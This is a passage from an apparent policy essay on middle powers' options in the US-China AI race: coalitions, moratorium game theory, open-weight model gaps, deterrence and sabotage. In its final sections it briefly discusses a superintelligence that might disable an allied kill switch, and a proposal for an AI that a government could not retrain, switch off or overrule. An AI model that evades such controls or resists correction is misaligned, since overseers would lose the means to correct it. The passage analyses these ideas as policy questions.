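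Coalition members would set the red lines and penalties in advance and impose the penalties together, so that a superpower could not single out one member for retaliation.

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's output and 20% of its population. The EU and India together would narrowly qualify, with most of the output coming from the EU and most of the people from India. Without India or China, the coalition would need a long list of poorer countries to reach the population threshold of about 1.6 billion. The EU and India have both joined Pax Silica, so they would have to threaten the country whose AI supply chains they had agreed to support.

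*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of inspections that the proposal could borrow. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. MIRI argues that such an agreement could work without every country, provided its members control advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing. A coalition that included the United States would meet that condition, but middle powers alone would not.

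The coalition would eventually have to win over at least one superpower. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to challenge the assumption that stopping is always against a state's interest. In its model, whether a state benefits from stopping depends on its capacity, the size of the winner's advantage and the degree of uncertainty.

A simpler calculation shows why a superpower might agree to a moratorium. Suppose it values winning the race at 10, losing at −10, losing control of the AI at −100, and a moratorium that binds both sides at 0. With a 70% chance of winning and no danger of losing control, racing is worth 4 on average. The superpower would prefer the moratorium if it put the chance of losing control above about 4%. If it were 90% sure of winning, that threshold would rise to about 7%. A leader therefore becomes harder to persuade as it pulls ahead, which is also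 when other states have more reason to try.

The plan's designers accept that timing is its main weakness. A superpower that believes superintelligence is a few years away may tolerate even complete economic isolation until then. Washington or Beijing could also offer individual members good terms to leave. The designers suggest heavy penalties for leaving, but they rely more on members believing that even the best outcome of the race would end their independence, which would make them hard to buy off.

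In Walt's terms, the plan depends on perceived threat, but this threat is unusual because it does not require hostile intentions. A well-meaning leader could still lose control of its AI. If many governments came to believe this, Walt's theory would predict much more balancing than there has been so far. But they would have to believe it early enough, and they have argued much more about access to AI than about stopping it.

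### How the speed of progress and the gap change the choice

These arguments apply under different conditions. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), Alasdair Phillips-Robins, Teddy Tawil and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment sort the possibilities by the speed of frontier progress and by the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives such as open-weight models. The table uses their names for the possibilities, but its last column is an inference from the arguments above.

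| Carnegie scenario | Progress | Gap | What weaker states would probably do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Join on whatever terms they can get, unless a coalition already exists |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Bargain for access, with time to build a coalition if bargaining fails |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Hedge, and compete to adopt AI quickly |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Hedge, with little reason to join or oppose anyone |

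In the Chokepoint World scenario, a few companies find advances that others cannot easily copy. They stop competitors from training cheaper models on their outputs, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. The gap with China grows quickly, and American security agencies push to keep the most powerful models from foreigners. Weaker states would want a coalition most in these conditions but would have the least time to form one. Winter-Levy and colleagues advise governments to seek control over part of the supply chain now, because such control is useful in almost every scenario and most useful in this one.

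Conditions for a coalition are best in the Tiered Access scenario, where the large gap gives states a reason to cooperate and slow progress gives them years to do so before their contribution stops mattering. When the gap is small, states have less reason to cooperate because of open-weight models.

In December 2026 the gap was still fairly small. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day a public proprietary model matched its score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, so there is no clear sign that the gap has widened. But these figures leave out unreleased American models, and including them would make the gap larger.

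The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model was 6–7 months behind, according to Epoch AI's Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Washington is also most likely to restrict access in areas like this one, so open-weight models are a weaker substitute where allies may need one most.

If AI progress speeds up, the gap in ability can also grow while the delay in months stays the same. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete. Closed models have been doubling that length about every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. If they doubled it every two months, the same delay would mean tasks about 4.6 times as long. Very fast progress could therefore move the world from Transform or Die into Chokepoint World even if open-weight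 developers stayed 4.4 months behind. For now, open models are catching up, since Mozilla finds that they double their task length every 3.9 months.

Experts disagree about how long only a few actors will be able to build frontier AI models. The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed its members and people at partner institutes abroad from 30 April to 16 June 2026 and received 362 responses. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that 46% expected only two or three actors to be able to build frontier models in 2035, while 54% expected dozens. Only about 10% placed themselves near the midpoint of the scale.

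The even split partly reflects who answered. About 61% of respondents aged 35 to 49 expected concentration, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over, who were the largest age group. Of those who gave a location, 84% were in North America, so the results are weak evidence of what the Japanese or German government expects. The survey closed four days after the June cut-off, too early for most answers to take the cut-off into account. Respondents were predicting who would be able to build frontier AI, and a state's expectations about that do not determine whom it will side with.

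The same respondents' answers give little reason to expect a coalition of middle powers. More than 80% expected AI governance in 2035 to be more fragmented than coherent. When asked what could bring about a binding international agreement, they most often chose a deal between the United States and China.

### Two leaders instead of one

Because China is also a leading AI power, a state that joins either China or the United States also opposes the other. Japan can align with the United States, the strongest AI power, and thereby balance against China, its most threatening neighbour. A coalition of all the states trailing the United States would have to include China, and many American allies would find that more frightening than American dominance. Two rival blocs are therefore more likely than a single coalition against the leader.

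A strong rival also keeps the other states useful for longer. In the illustration where the leader has 30% of world output and grows by 30% a year, suppose a rival has 20% and grows just as fast. The leader then needs about 6.9 years, up from 3.6, to outproduce everyone else combined. Until then, the remaining countries, which start with 50%, can still join the rival and together outproduce the leader.

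One problem for Forethought's plan is that the United States needs its allies because it might lose to China, so the more they help it win, the less valuable their later help becomes. Anthropic has described two scenarios for 2028, one in which democracies have a commanding lead and one in which China is close to the frontier, and recommends stricter chip controls to bring about the first. Anthropic would benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors fell behind, but a Dutch or Japanese government could share its view of China and still not want the American lead to become too large.

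How the two leaders sell their AI also matters. Leicht writes in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* that if both restrict access to their best models, middle powers "must pick a patron". If both sell freely, a country can deal with each and mainly needs enough income to buy what it wants. Leicht thinks the hardest case is if the United States restricts its models while China gives away slightly weaker ones. A country then has to choose between costly access to the best models and cheaper access to weaker ones, and may find out too late that it needed the best models for its security.

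The world at the end of 2026 looked most like this last case, though Washington was still selling its models to most countries. Kazakhstan belongs to both leaders' groupings and can gain from each while neither forces it to choose. *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (Chan and Tang, 2026) reports that the Kazakh government signed a deal worth up to $10 billion for a "data center valley" involving Nvidia, and that Chinese investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025, according to Kazakh officials. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told Chan and Tang that "everyone is hedging" but that her country was in a very precarious position.

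### Nuclear weapons and sabotage

Output matters less to a country that can destroy its attacker's cities. Nuclear weapons helped Russia and China avoid joining the American side after 1991, and they could do the same for a state that falls behind in AI. AI might weaken that protection by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers or by making impenetrable missile defences. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's reply that states could use countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. They add that the mere fear of losing a deterrent could make governments quicker to use it in a crisis.

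A nuclear-armed middle power, such as Britain or France, could use its weapons to resist conquest more easily than to stop another country's AI programme. A nuclear threat needs a clear trigger, and AI progress has no obvious threshold that could serve as one. The state would also have no small step to take between issuing a warning and causing a catastrophe. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls such red lines "hazy and terminal" for these reasons. Nuclear weapons could let a few states stay outside a leader's camp, but they are of little use for demanding access to its models.

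A rival that cannot catch up might try to slow the leader down, by cyberattack or by bombing data centres. Its incentive is strongest when it can see it is about to lose, so the leader has good reason to hide how far ahead it is. That secrecy would make it harder for other states to decide when to balance against the leader. AI is already hard to measure because, as Rendall and colleagues note, governments cannot count it like planes or missiles. Savic and Shirkey argue that this kind of uncertainty leads states to wait.

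Sabotage was common in *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing exercise in which people play governments and technology companies competing to build very powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Attacks on the chip supply slowed progress but did not stop it. Several teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time, so a single dominant leader was less common than one might expect in a race.

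These results come from what the three lead facilitators recalled to an independent interviewer, not from a count of outcomes. Players may also have been more willing to attack because losing a game does far less harm than losing a war. The main roles were the United States, China and their companies, so the blocs consisted mostly of companies following their own governments, and this is weak evidence about which side Germany or Indonesia would take.

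If sabotage were likely, it could hold the leader back and give weaker states more time to organise. But hosting the leader's data centres would also be more dangerous, as the UAE found in 2026, and governments might ask for military protection as well as AI in return.

### Promises the leader could break

The leader may stop keeping any terms it agreed to once it no longer needs allies. In the illustration, if the leader grows by 6% a year, the others could still outweigh it for about 30 years, so breaking a promise early would be risky. If it grows by 30% a year, they could outweigh it for less than four years. Allies that expect the leader to break its promises should ask for their reward at the start or insist on something that will still restrain it later.

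One idea in Forethought's plan, credited there to the AI Futures Project, is a kill switch that would let allies destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew their access to frontier AI. Washington would probably accept this threat to its most valuable assets only while it badly needed the allies' chips. A superintelligence might also find a way to disable the switch, and hostile states could try to steal it.

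Forethought's other proposal is to build limits into the AI itself. Middle powers would demand that superintelligence refuse to help the United States attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. In return, other countries would trade with the United States and leave its data centres alone. The United States could still become far richer than everyone else. If the limit worked, it would solve the commitment problem that has undermined many bargains with rising states. Rendall and colleagues also mention binding commitments as a benefit that advanced AI might bring to international relations.

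A future American government could still try to remove the limit by retraining the AI, switching it off, building a stronger one, changing the law or sending soldiers to the data centres. To rule this out, the United States would have to permanently hand political and military power to an AI it could not overrule, which Forethought acknowledges may seem insane to Americans. Inspectors would also find this arrangement very hard to check. They could examine how a company had trained the AI, but they would also have to establish that no combination of people and other AIs could defeat it, which Forethought compares to working out who would win a civil war.

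Facilitators who ran the *Intelligence Rising* game concluded that good outcomes often required ideologically opposed states to agree to respect each other's autonomy. They also found that trust was hard to establish and deception was common, even after players had agreed to slow down.

Weaker promises might still be worth having. Forethought suggests that middle powers start by asking to see the rules that govern AI used by the US government, and by arguing that military AI should obey international law. Washington could abandon such rules, but allies who could see this happening would have some warning. That would help only if they could still respond, for example by withholding chipmaking machines, so they would do better to ask while the United States still depends on those machines.
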